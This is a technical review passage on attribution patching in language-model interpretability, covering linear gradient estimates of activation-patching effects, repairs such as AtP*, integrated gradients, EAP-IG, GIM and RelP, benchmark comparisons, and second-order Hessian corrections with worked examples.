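Suppose the scores on the clean prompt are 7 and 1, so the gap is 6 and w is 0.9975. The query from the contrasting prompt gives scores of 2 and 4, so the gap becomes −2 and w falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The gradient of w with respect to the gap is w(1 − w), or 0.00247, and the gap changes by −8, so the linear estimate is −0.020, about 45 times too small. If the metric rises by 4 for each unit of w, patching the query lowers it by 3.51, while attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.08.

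The estimate's accuracy depends on the starting point. Going the other way, from a gap of −2 to 6, the gradient is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.840, close to the true change of 0.878. Going from equal scores to a gap of 6 gives an estimate of 1.5 for a true change of 0.498, which would put the attention weight at 2. Overestimates like this are less harmful because exact patches of the top candidates will reveal them.

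Kramár and colleagues found this failure in the language model Pythia-12B. On the prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing, attribution patching gave low estimates for many queries and keys with large true effects. Patching them often changed the attention weights a great deal, as expected if saturation caused the low estimates.

They fix this by calculating the softmax exactly and linearizing only what comes after it. They combine the contrasting query with the clean keys to get the new attention weights, subtract the old weights, and multiply the difference by the metric's gradient with respect to the attention weights. In the example above, this gives −0.878 × 4 = −3.51, which is exact because the metric is linear in w. In a real model, linearizing the layers after the softmax still introduces some error.

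Keys take more work, because a token's key affects the attention weights of every later token. For a prompt of T tokens, the obvious method calculates T weights for each pair of key and query, so the computation grows with T³. But when one score changes, all the other weights in the row change by the same factor. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a new key raises the first to 0.75, the others halve to 0.15 and 0.10. A single number therefore describes the change to the whole row, and the computation grows only with T². Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompts, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

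### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

A component's output can reach the answer directly through the residual stream, or indirectly by changing what later components do. The two effects can have opposite signs. In GPT-2 Small, for example, disabling a head that copies the right name into the answer causes some later heads to change their attention and partly make up for the loss.

Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of +9, for a total of −1. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the total becomes −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, a tenth of its true size. Understating the indirect effect by 10% gives −1.9, which is also wrong but wouldn't cause the component to be overlooked.

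Kramár and colleagues address the cancellation with a method called GradDrop. For each of the model's L layers in turn, they set the gradient through that layer's output to zero and recompute every estimate. They then add up the absolute values of each component's L estimates and divide by L − 1, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

In the example, suppose the model has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves only the direct effect, which has an absolute value of 10. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other nine leaves the estimate at 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 0.9) / 10 = 1.09, which happens to be close to the true size of 1, but with 21 layers it would be 0.60. GradDrop can rank a hidden component higher, but its score doesn't reliably estimate the size of the effect or show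 its sign.

It also costs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B it greatly improved the ranks of the three most underrated neurons. To see whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. The two high ratios fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, indirect effects must have cancelled each other. Three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

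Cancellation can also happen between parts of a single activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest moves the output the other way. They trained a method to find one direction in the last residual stream of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, as it judged film reviews. Patching only this direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire stream. A small estimate for a whole activation therefore doesn't show that its parts have small effects.

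### Results in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues call the version of attribution patching with both repairs AtP*. To evaluate it, they patched components exactly, starting with the highest estimate, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. The count included the compute used for the estimates and one exact patch for each component checked. A perfect ranking would need only one pass per component found.

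Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with methods that use no gradients, such as patching components in random order, or patching large blocks and then searching the blocks with the biggest effects. Plain attribution patching beat all of these, and the repairs improved it further. The repairs mattered most for finding all the top components. When the researchers required only 90% of them, the remaining false negatives did much less harm because they were a small minority.

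They also tried two unrelated pieces of text as the clean and contrasting prompts, a much less controlled change, and attribution patching was only somewhat less effective. When they averaged over many prompt pairs, GradDrop helped less, since effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another. They recommend both GradDrop and the softmax repair for a single pair. Over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and the plain method for neurons.

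Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates ranked effects, but not how close they came to the true effect sizes. They used only Pythia models.

### A statistical check for missed components

Neither repair guarantees that every important component gets a high estimate. Exactly checking every component with a low estimate would take as much compute as not using the gradient at all, so Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of these components, including each one with a fixed probability p. After many runs, they estimate a component's effect by subtracting the average effect of the groups without it from the average effect of the groups with it. Every run adds evidence about all the components being checked.

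They then calculate an upper limit on the size of any effect they might have missed. For each component outside the top 1,024 estimates, they test the null hypothesis that its true effect is at least some size θ. They use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. To conclude that they have missed no effect that large, they have to reject the hypothesis for every component, so the result depends on the largest p-value. The upper limit is the smallest θ that passes at 99% confidence. Because every component has to pass, testing thousands of them does not inflate the false-alarm rate the way it would in a search for any one significant result.

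In one of their examples, the limit fell fairly early to the true effect of the largest missed component. In another, where no large component had been missed, the limit kept falling as they added more groups.

The check doesn't use gradients, so saturation cannot cause the same errors, but it assumes that effects roughly add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for each one is off by p times the sum of its interactions with the others. Smaller groups reduce this bias but require more runs, because each component appears in fewer of them. The t-test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed, and Kramár and colleagues say this tended to be true when they looked.

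### Agreement varies by task and by model

Zhang and Wang give the widest comparison of estimated and true effect sizes. The table breaks down the errors of 7% to 69% mentioned earlier by model and task. In each case, the errors cover the five components with the largest exact effects.

| Model | Identifying names | Completing facts | Greater number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18% | not tested | 44% |
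| Pythia-410M | 22% | 69% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 42% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 52% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 53% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | 61% | not tested |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Errors on facts are roughly three times as large as errors on names in every model tested on both. The contrasting prompts may partly explain this, because Zhang and Wang swapped one name for another in the name task but inserted a random token in the other two. The 7% for Gemma-2-2B may not be comparable with the rest of its column, since Gemma splits two-digit numbers into several tokens and the task requires replacing a number as a single token.

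Estimates can rank components well even when their sizes are far off. Zhang and Wang also computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of components in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, despite Gemma's 52% error. If there are no ties, these values mean that about 68% and 86% of pairs are in the right order. Individual components can still be far out of place. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by its estimate, which is 4.4 times too small.

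A few exact patches can reduce such errors. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patched a representative sample of neurons, added the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates, and used the remaining time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17–26% lower than when they used the same total time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because taking the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. The top ten neurons were nearly all correct with or without the correction, so it mainly helps people who need the sizes of the effects.

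They also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts and using it to correct averages over new ones. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this correction cut the error on facts by 75–79%, but on names it raised the error in one model by 52%.

The worst agreement between linear estimates and exact effects comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" for "right", using a synonym or deleting the text. To measure the exact effects, they restored the original activations in one attention layer at a time and recorded the change in the error of the predicted movement. The linear estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects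 in GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 (p = 0.49) in π0.5.

That p-value implies about 60 measurements, for which a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.33. The data are therefore compatible with a weak correlation in π0.5, but not with one close to that in GR00T N1.7. The most striking errors were in sign. In four layers of π0.5, restoring the original activations improved the predicted movement, with exact effects from −0.05 to −0.35, but the gradient estimates were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013.

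Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that there is a threshold or saturation in these layers, and more generally that nonlinear effects build up between the early layers and the output. Directional changes can't be the whole explanation, because leaving them out raised the Pearson correlation only to 0.097 and the Spearman correlation from 0.097 to 0.251. The size of the patched component can't be the whole explanation either, since they patched whole attention layers in both models. They ran each model at the numerical precision of its public release, so rounding errors in π0.5's very small gradients are another possible explanation. Recomputing a few of those gradients at higher precision would test this.

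## Averaging gradients along a path and changing the backward pass

A linear estimate uses the gradient at a single point, so it becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes along the step. One remedy is to average gradients computed at several points. Another is to keep the single backward pass but change the rules for computing it. Both can improve the rankings, but they can also change which intervention the scores describe.

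### Integrated gradients

Suppose an input moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x. After a fraction α of the way it is at x′ + α(x − x′), and by the chain rule the output there is changing at the rate

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change in output:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

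The term for feature i is its integrated gradients score, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. It still multiplies a step by a gradient, but the gradient is now averaged along the path. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline, a property that Sarpong and Commey call completeness.

In practice, programs replace the integral with the average gradient at a few points. The table shows this for f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the function from the section on gradient times input, as x moves from 0 to 1. The exact effect is 0.993. Each approximation divides the path into equal segments and takes one gradient per segment, either at the far end or in the middle.

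| Segments | Gradient at the end of each | Gradient in the middle of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.983 |

With one segment and the gradient taken at its end, the method is gradient times input. Averaging the gradient at five segment midpoints gives an estimate within 4% of the exact effect. Using the five segment end points instead underestimates the effect by 42%, because none of them falls in the steep part near zero.

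### Moving one component or all of them

With several inputs, the result depends on which inputs change along the path. Take f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Setting either input alone to zero lowers the output by 1. If only x₁ changes, its gradient is 1 along the whole path, so it correctly scores 1. If both change together, the gradient for x₁ is α, the fraction of the path covered. This averages ½, so each input scores ½.

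Now take the capped sum 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), again with both inputs equal to 1. When both inputs move together, each gradient is 1 until halfway and 0 after that, so each input again scores ½. The two functions get identical scores, although removing one input changes the output by 1 in the first and 0 in the second. In both cases, the scores correctly add up to the effect of removing both inputs.

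So if we move one component at a time, the estimate converges to that component's exact effect as the number of points grows. But this takes several forward and backward passes per component, whereas making the change directly takes one forward pass. Moving all components together is practical because all the scores share the same few passes.

The shape of the path also affects how the total is divided among the inputs, but not the total itself. If x₁ moves first in the product x₁x₂ and x₂ follows, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Sarpong and Commey list other paths, including ones that adapt to the model and ones defined by a generative model.

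### The baseline

The baseline decides which change the scores describe. In the example above, moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but moving it from 0.5 to 1 raises it by only 0.075, and both numbers are exact. To avoid relying on one baseline, people can average the scores over many baselines, often drawn from the training data. This is different from averaging the baselines first. Averaging the scores for baselines of 0 and 0.5 gives 0.534, while using their average, 0.25, as the single baseline gives 0.280.

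Averaging gradients along a path helps less reliably for text, where the points along the path are blends of token embeddings that the model never normally receives. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens with spaces one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the average share of the output lost. A larger loss means that the method found more important tokens. On a set of yes/no questions, the loss in Gemma-2 2B was 0.51 for integrated gradients and 0.09 for gradient times input. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, integrated gradients found nothing useful, with a loss of 0.00 compared with 0.27 for gradient times input.

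### Integrating through a network

For internal activations, the baseline comes from the contrasting prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching in a method called EAP-IG. The method blends the token embeddings of the clean and contrasting prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradient at the input of the later component. It then multiplies this average by the full change in the earlier component's output. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the divergence's gradient is zero only on the clean prompt.

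Everything in the network moves along this path, so the score doesn't estimate the effect of patching one edge. It also doesn't quite recover the total change in the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) points out that an activation may not change at a steady rate when the input does. Conductance, an earlier method, multiplies the gradient at each point on the path by the activation's change there, while EAP-IG averages the gradients before multiplying by the activation's total change. Suppose an input x passes through a single activation h = x² and the output is h². Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. As the number of points grows, conductance approaches 1, but EAP-IG approaches ⅔.

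A variant by Marks and colleagues blends the activations themselves. As defined, it moves one component at a time, which would recover each component's exact effect. In practice, it saves computation by moving all the components of one sublayer together, such as all the features in one block of attention heads. These components don't feed into one another, but later layers can still combine them, so only the sublayer's total effect is guaranteed to be exact. Hanna and colleagues found that this slower method worked about as well as their own.

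### Better circuits from equally poor estimates

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they found. To measure it, they ran the model on the clean prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the contrasting prompt. Faithfulness is

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the resulting metric, b is the full model's metric on the clean prompt and b′ is its metric on the contrasting one. A circuit that preserves the behaviour completely scores 1.

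In GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG with five blends equalled or beat plain edge attribution patching on all six tasks. On matching capitals to countries, EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because the method missed the crucial edge from the token embeddings to the first layer of neurons. On identifying names, both methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

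The evidence is mixed for the obvious explanation, that EAP-IG estimates the exact effects better. Its errors were smaller on average, but only by a tiny fraction of their size. Its Pearson correlation with exact patching was higher, always above 0.8, but its rank correlation over all edges was lower. It agreed better with exact patching mainly on the top 50 or so edges.

The faithfulness test may favour EAP-IG, because the test replaces nearly all the edges at once, which is much closer to moving the whole network than to patching one edge. If so, a method could find more faithful circuits without estimating individual patches any better.

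### Choosing the points differently

Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging two gradients, one from each prompt. EAP-IG with five blends beat this only on subject–verb agreement. Averaging the two gradients is exact for any quadratic function, because its gradient changes at a constant rate along the path.

The gradient at the midpoint of a step also gives the exact change for a quadratic. If c is the midpoint and δ is the full step, f(c + δ/2) and f(c − δ/2) contain the same curvature term, which cancels when they are subtracted. Tanyel and Ayvaz use this to prove that, for patching a whole activation, the midpoint estimate has an error of only third order in the step. Both the midpoint estimate and the average of the gradients at the two ends can still be inaccurate over long steps. For 1 − e^(−5x) between x = 0 and x = 1, the midpoint gives 0.410 and the average of the two ends gives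 2.517, while the actual change is 0.993.

The cancellation also fails for a patch that makes only part of the change. If the patch is v and the full change is δ, the midpoint estimate leaves out ½ vᵀH(v − δ), which is generally nonzero unless v = δ. The midpoint needs its own forward and backward pass for each activation, so it takes more compute than patching that activation exactly, but one gradient gives first-order estimates for every possible part of the activation.

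Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a bent path instead of a straight one in *EAP-GP*. For one edge in the name task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method starts at the clean activation and takes five steps, each in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output with the contrasting activation.

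Their diagnosis seems partly mistaken. Where the gradient is near zero, the output barely changes, so that stretch of the path should add almost nothing to the score. The problem is taking too few points on the steep stretch. The method also multiplies the average gradient by the overall change in activation, as if the path were straight. On a curved path, the fundamental theorem of calculus requires multiplying each gradient by the movement at that point. Five steps of fixed length also may not end at the contrasting activation. The scores are therefore not guaranteed to recover the effect of any particular patch, even with many steps.

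Comparisons of EAP-GP with EAP-IG conflict. Zhang, Dong and colleagues removed 97.5% of GPT-2 Small's edges and report a faithfulness on the names task of 80.1% for EAP-GP, 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for plain EAP. EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds, EAP-IG 49.7 and plain EAP 12.6. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that EAP-IG did better than EAP-GP in two models, one trained normally and one adversarially. In the normally trained model, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size on the names task was −0.97 for EAP-GP and 0.87 for EAP-IG. EAP-IG still scored higher when the circuits were assembled differently, so disconnected edges don't explain the difference.

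### Attention that compensates

Averaging over a path helps when the gradient at one point is unrepresentative. But sometimes the gradient is near zero because the exact effect of the change is near zero, even though the component matters. Edin and colleagues show how this happens in attention.

Suppose an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Removing the first token's attention score, which is the input to the softmax, moves all the weight to the second token. That token has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

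The gradient with respect to token j's score is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is a token's attention weight and g is the output's sensitivity to that weight. In the example, g is just the value the head copies. For the first token, the comparison with the second gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the third has no weight, so the gradient is zero. The linear estimate is exactly right about removing one score. It is wrong about removing both, because two zeros add up to zero and the real change is −1.

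In the saturated softmax case that Kramár and colleagues corrected, a single patch had a large effect that the gradient missed. Here, removing one score has no effect, so recalculating the softmax exactly, as they did, would still give zero.

Edin and colleagues measured how common this is by searching the most important 1% of attention weights for cases where several tokens had similar sensitivities. Every input contained such cases, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The way they selected the cases nearly guarantees this gap, so the counts are more informative.

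### The three changes in GIM

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass.

GIM computes gradients through attention at a higher softmax temperature. It divides the scores by 2 and recalculates the weights, which makes them more even. Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0 and the values are again 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the gradient for the first score is 0.0045. Halving the scores raises the third weight to 0.063 and the gradient to 0.030, or to 0.015 if the program keeps the chain rule's factor of ½.

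Lowering the first score to 0 reduces the output by 0.009, while lowering both reduces it by 0.324. The ordinary linear estimate is 0.018 for each score. GIM's temperature change raises this estimate to 0.12 (or 0.06), which is much too large for one score but brings the sum closer to the joint effect. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature by experiment, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be the right size.

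**Frozen normalization.** GIM treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant. As the previous section showed, this helps when a patch changes the direction of the residual stream but not its length. Removing a component usually changes the length too, and LayerNorm then scales up whatever is left. For example, dividing the stream (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives a first entry of 0.6. Removing the 4 raises that entry to 1. The ordinary linear estimate of the increase is 0.384, close to the true 0.4, but with a frozen divisor the estimate is zero. The frozen estimate measures what the component contributes before LayerNorm rescales the rest of the stream.

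Attention scores are products of queries and keys, and a change earlier in the network can affect both. In Edin and colleagues' example, an activation x = 3 produces a query of 4x = 12 and a key of 5x = 15, with a product of 180. The gradient is 120, so the linear estimate is that setting x to zero lowers the product by 360, twice the actual drop. GIM halves the gradient at these products, where attention weights multiply values, and where one part of a neuron layer multiplies another.

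Halving is exact here only because x goes to zero. If the contrasting prompt gives x = 2, the product falls by 100. The ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved one is 60, so halving increases the error from 20 to 40. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that a component may affect the query much more than the key, which makes dividing by two too crude.

They tested the three changes by removing one at a time and measuring token attributions for five models on six datasets. Without the halving, replacing the top-ranked tokens removed a smaller share of the output in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma-2 2B on the yes/no questions, the share fell from 0.59 to 0.09. Without the temperature change, the share changed by less than 0.1 in 28 of the 30 combinations, sometimes upwards. Attention compensation is the most original idea in the method, but it seems to account for little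 of the improvement in token attribution. They did not repeat this test for circuits.

GIM's scores are best read as rough estimates of the effect of removing a component together with others that would have compensated for it. Edin and colleagues note that whether this is the right effect to estimate depends on the causal question, and that they assumed every change affects all the interacting attention scores.

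### The propagation rules in RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, comes from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output backwards and shares it out among the inputs of each layer. The main rules are:

- In a linear layer, use the ordinary gradient.
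- In LayerNorm, hold the divisor constant.
- In a smooth activation function such as SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x, hold that number constant.
- Where two activations multiply each other, halve the gradient.

The rule for activation functions replaces the slope at x with the slope of the straight line from zero to x. SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at x = −1.28. Its gradient there is zero, so a linear estimate of the effect of setting x to zero is also zero. The straight line has a slope of 0.218, and multiplying it by 1.28 gives the correct rise of 0.28. If x is set to a value other than zero, the line gives only an approximation.

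RelP therefore gives the effect of a patch in a simplified model, whose divisors and multipliers keep their values from the clean prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well this matches patching in the real model on 100 prompt pairs from the name task. The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with the exact effects, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it.

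| Model | Neuron-layer outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
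| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

These gains are large and require no extra passes. Pearson correlation measures agreement with the intended intervention, which circuit faithfulness does not, but it ignores errors of scale. The results also cover only one task with templated sentences, and they are weakest for the largest model.

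Arora and colleagues use a stricter version that also holds the attention weights constant, so a component gets no credit for changing them. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they preserved nearly all of the behaviour by keeping about 200 neurons and setting the rest to their average values. RelP gave better circuits than integrated gradients in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten.

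### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarizes the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do the task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the effects of components that hurt its performance.

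The difference matters because CPR can exceed 1. A circuit that keeps the helpful components and drops the harmful ones can favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The table gives CPR results from Edin and colleagues. The average covers eleven combinations of model and task, including arithmetic and school science questions.

| Method | Average | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
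|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.30 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching of each edge | not tested | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

In Qwen-2.5, GIM and EAP-IG with blended inputs both beat exact patching by a wide margin on both tasks. More accurate estimates of single-edge patches can't explain this, because perfect estimates would produce the same circuits as exact patching. The two methods more likely do better because they score edges for a joint change, and the benchmark replaces many edges together.

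On CMD, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding harmful components, because CMD ranks edges by absolute score and so adds those components to the circuit early. This objection has some merit for small circuits. But a circuit without those components doesn't represent the model faithfully, so the tie on CMD is probably the more relevant result for explaining how the model works.

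Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method in their comparison on the benchmark. Edin and colleagues did not include RelP in theirs, so we can't tell from their results which of the two modified backward passes finds better circuits.

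## Curvature in the rest of the network

The modified backward passes described in the previous section apply a fixed rule to each type of layer. A more direct repair is to measure the curvature that the linear estimate leaves out, and add it. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang did this for attribution patching. For a component with activation a and a patch that takes the step δ, their corrected estimate is

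∇f(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here f covers everything the model computes after the patched component, so H includes the curvature of all the later layers.

In the query–key example from Edin and colleagues, the product is 4x × 5x = 20x², and all the curvature comes from multiplying the query and the key together. The first derivative is 40x and the second is 40. Setting x from 3 to zero is a step of −3, which gives

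- a linear estimate of 120 × (−3) = −360
- a second-order term of ½ × 40 × (−3)² = +180
- a corrected estimate of −180, which is the true change.

Unlike halving the gradient, this correction is exact for other steps too, because the product is quadratic and has no higher-order terms. If x goes from 3 to 2, the corrected estimate is −120 + 20 = −100.

### Where the curvature comes from

A correction that needs less compute would use only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. For a neuron that receives z and outputs g(z), Zhang and Wang compared g″(z) with the second derivative of the model's output with respect to z. In three model families, the model's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750%. They conclude that the dominant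 error comes from the rest of the network, and that repairs based on local curvature, in which they include AtP* and GIM, are incomplete.

This comparison is unfair to local curvature. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the output with respect to z is

f′(a) · g″(z) + f″(a) · g′(z)²

The first term comes from the neuron's activation function and the second from the later layers. The first includes f′(a), the output's sensitivity to the neuron, which varies in size and sign across neurons. Zhang and Wang's local correction, ½ g″(z)δ², omits this factor. The correction could therefore correlate poorly with the full curvature even if the later layers were linear.

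Their other results better isolate the error from linearizing the activation function g. Replacing z with z′ has the same exact effect as replacing g(z) with g(z′), because both send the same value to the later layers, but only the first estimate has to linearize g. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for estimates made before the activation function and 6.2% for estimates made after it, so most of the error for neurons came from linearizing g. The second-order correction reduced the 35.4% to 15.6%, which is still worse than the plain estimate made after the activation function, and that estimate requires no extra computation.

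Zhang and Wang's conclusion holds almost by definition for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map and only later layers can add curvature. In GPT-2, their median estimate of how fast the Hessian changes along a patch fell from 0.065 for heads in the first layer to 0.0001 for heads in the last, which has the least computation after it. They found no such trend in Gemma-2-2B.

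Patches to keys differ again because they feed directly into a softmax. *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the attention head's new output exactly and uses the ordinary gradient for everything after it. This resembles the softmax repair in AtP*, but it also handles edits that change keys and values together. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 each and values of 1 and 0. If a new key raises the first weight to 0.9, the output rises by 0.4. If instead the first token's value changes to 3, the output rises by 1.0. Making both edits raises it by 2.2, which is 0.8 more than the sum of the separate effects, because the extra attention goes to a token whose value has also risen.

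In six settings with two small Qwen models, including this interaction reduced the error in the predicted change to the model's answer by 89–99.6%. The exact calculation had 76–98.5% less error than a version that kept only the interaction's leading quadratic part. Huang and colleagues also rotated keys as if their tokens were at other positions. Over 92,160 such edits, the plain gradient was less accurate than predicting no change, while the exact attention calculation reduced the gradient's error by 74–83%. Some of these edits were deliberately far too large for a linear estimate, and both methods were accurate for tiny rotations.

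The curvature that matters depends on where the patch enters the network. When the next operation is a simple nonlinear function or a softmax, computing it exactly removes much of the error without second derivatives.

### Computing the second-order term

The residual stream in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per token, so its Hessian for one token has more than five million entries. The correction doesn't need them individually. It needs Hδ, the Hessian–vector product, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the activation moves along δ. A program can get it in four steps:

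1. Compute the gradient, keeping a record of the computation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which gives a single number.
3. Run another backward pass from that number to the activation, which gives Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

In the query–key example, the gradient is 40x and the step is −3, so their product is −120x. Differentiating this product gives −120, multiplying by the step again gives 360, and half of that is 180.

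In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a Hessian–vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX for one image network and two transformers. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the transformers. Zhang and Wang report 2.2 seconds per prompt for all the components they tested in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching.

Covering all components this quickly requires putting their steps into one long δ and computing a single product. The correction for component i is then

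½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The first term is the correction for patching component i alone. The sum contains its interactions with every other component, which patching i alone would not trigger. For f = u₁u₂, with both inputs going from 1 to 0, the linear estimate of −1 is already exact for patching either input alone. The batched correction changes each estimate to −0.5. These add up to −1, the exact effect of patching both inputs, so the batched version describes a joint change, as integrated gradients does when all components move together.

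These interactions can be much larger than the term of interest. Zhang and colleagues measured them for the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the name task. For each head, they squared its interactions with the others and took the square root of the sum. The median result was 77 times the head's own curvature. Giving the steps random signs makes the interactions cancel on average, but reducing the remaining noise to the size of the head's own curvature would take about 77², or 5,900, products, compared with 1,152 for computing one product per head.

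Separate products avoid the mixing, but each takes more computation than patching the component exactly. An exact patch needs one forward pass and leaves no error. Zhang and colleagues found that one product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16. Separate products are therefore more useful for understanding the error than for saving time.

### A score for unreliable estimates

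Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the linear estimate:

|½ δᵀHδ| / |∇f(a) · δ|

Despite the name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. In the query–key example, the score is 180/360 = 0.5, which equals the error divided by the estimate. In general, the score and this ratio differ by an amount that depends on the remainder.

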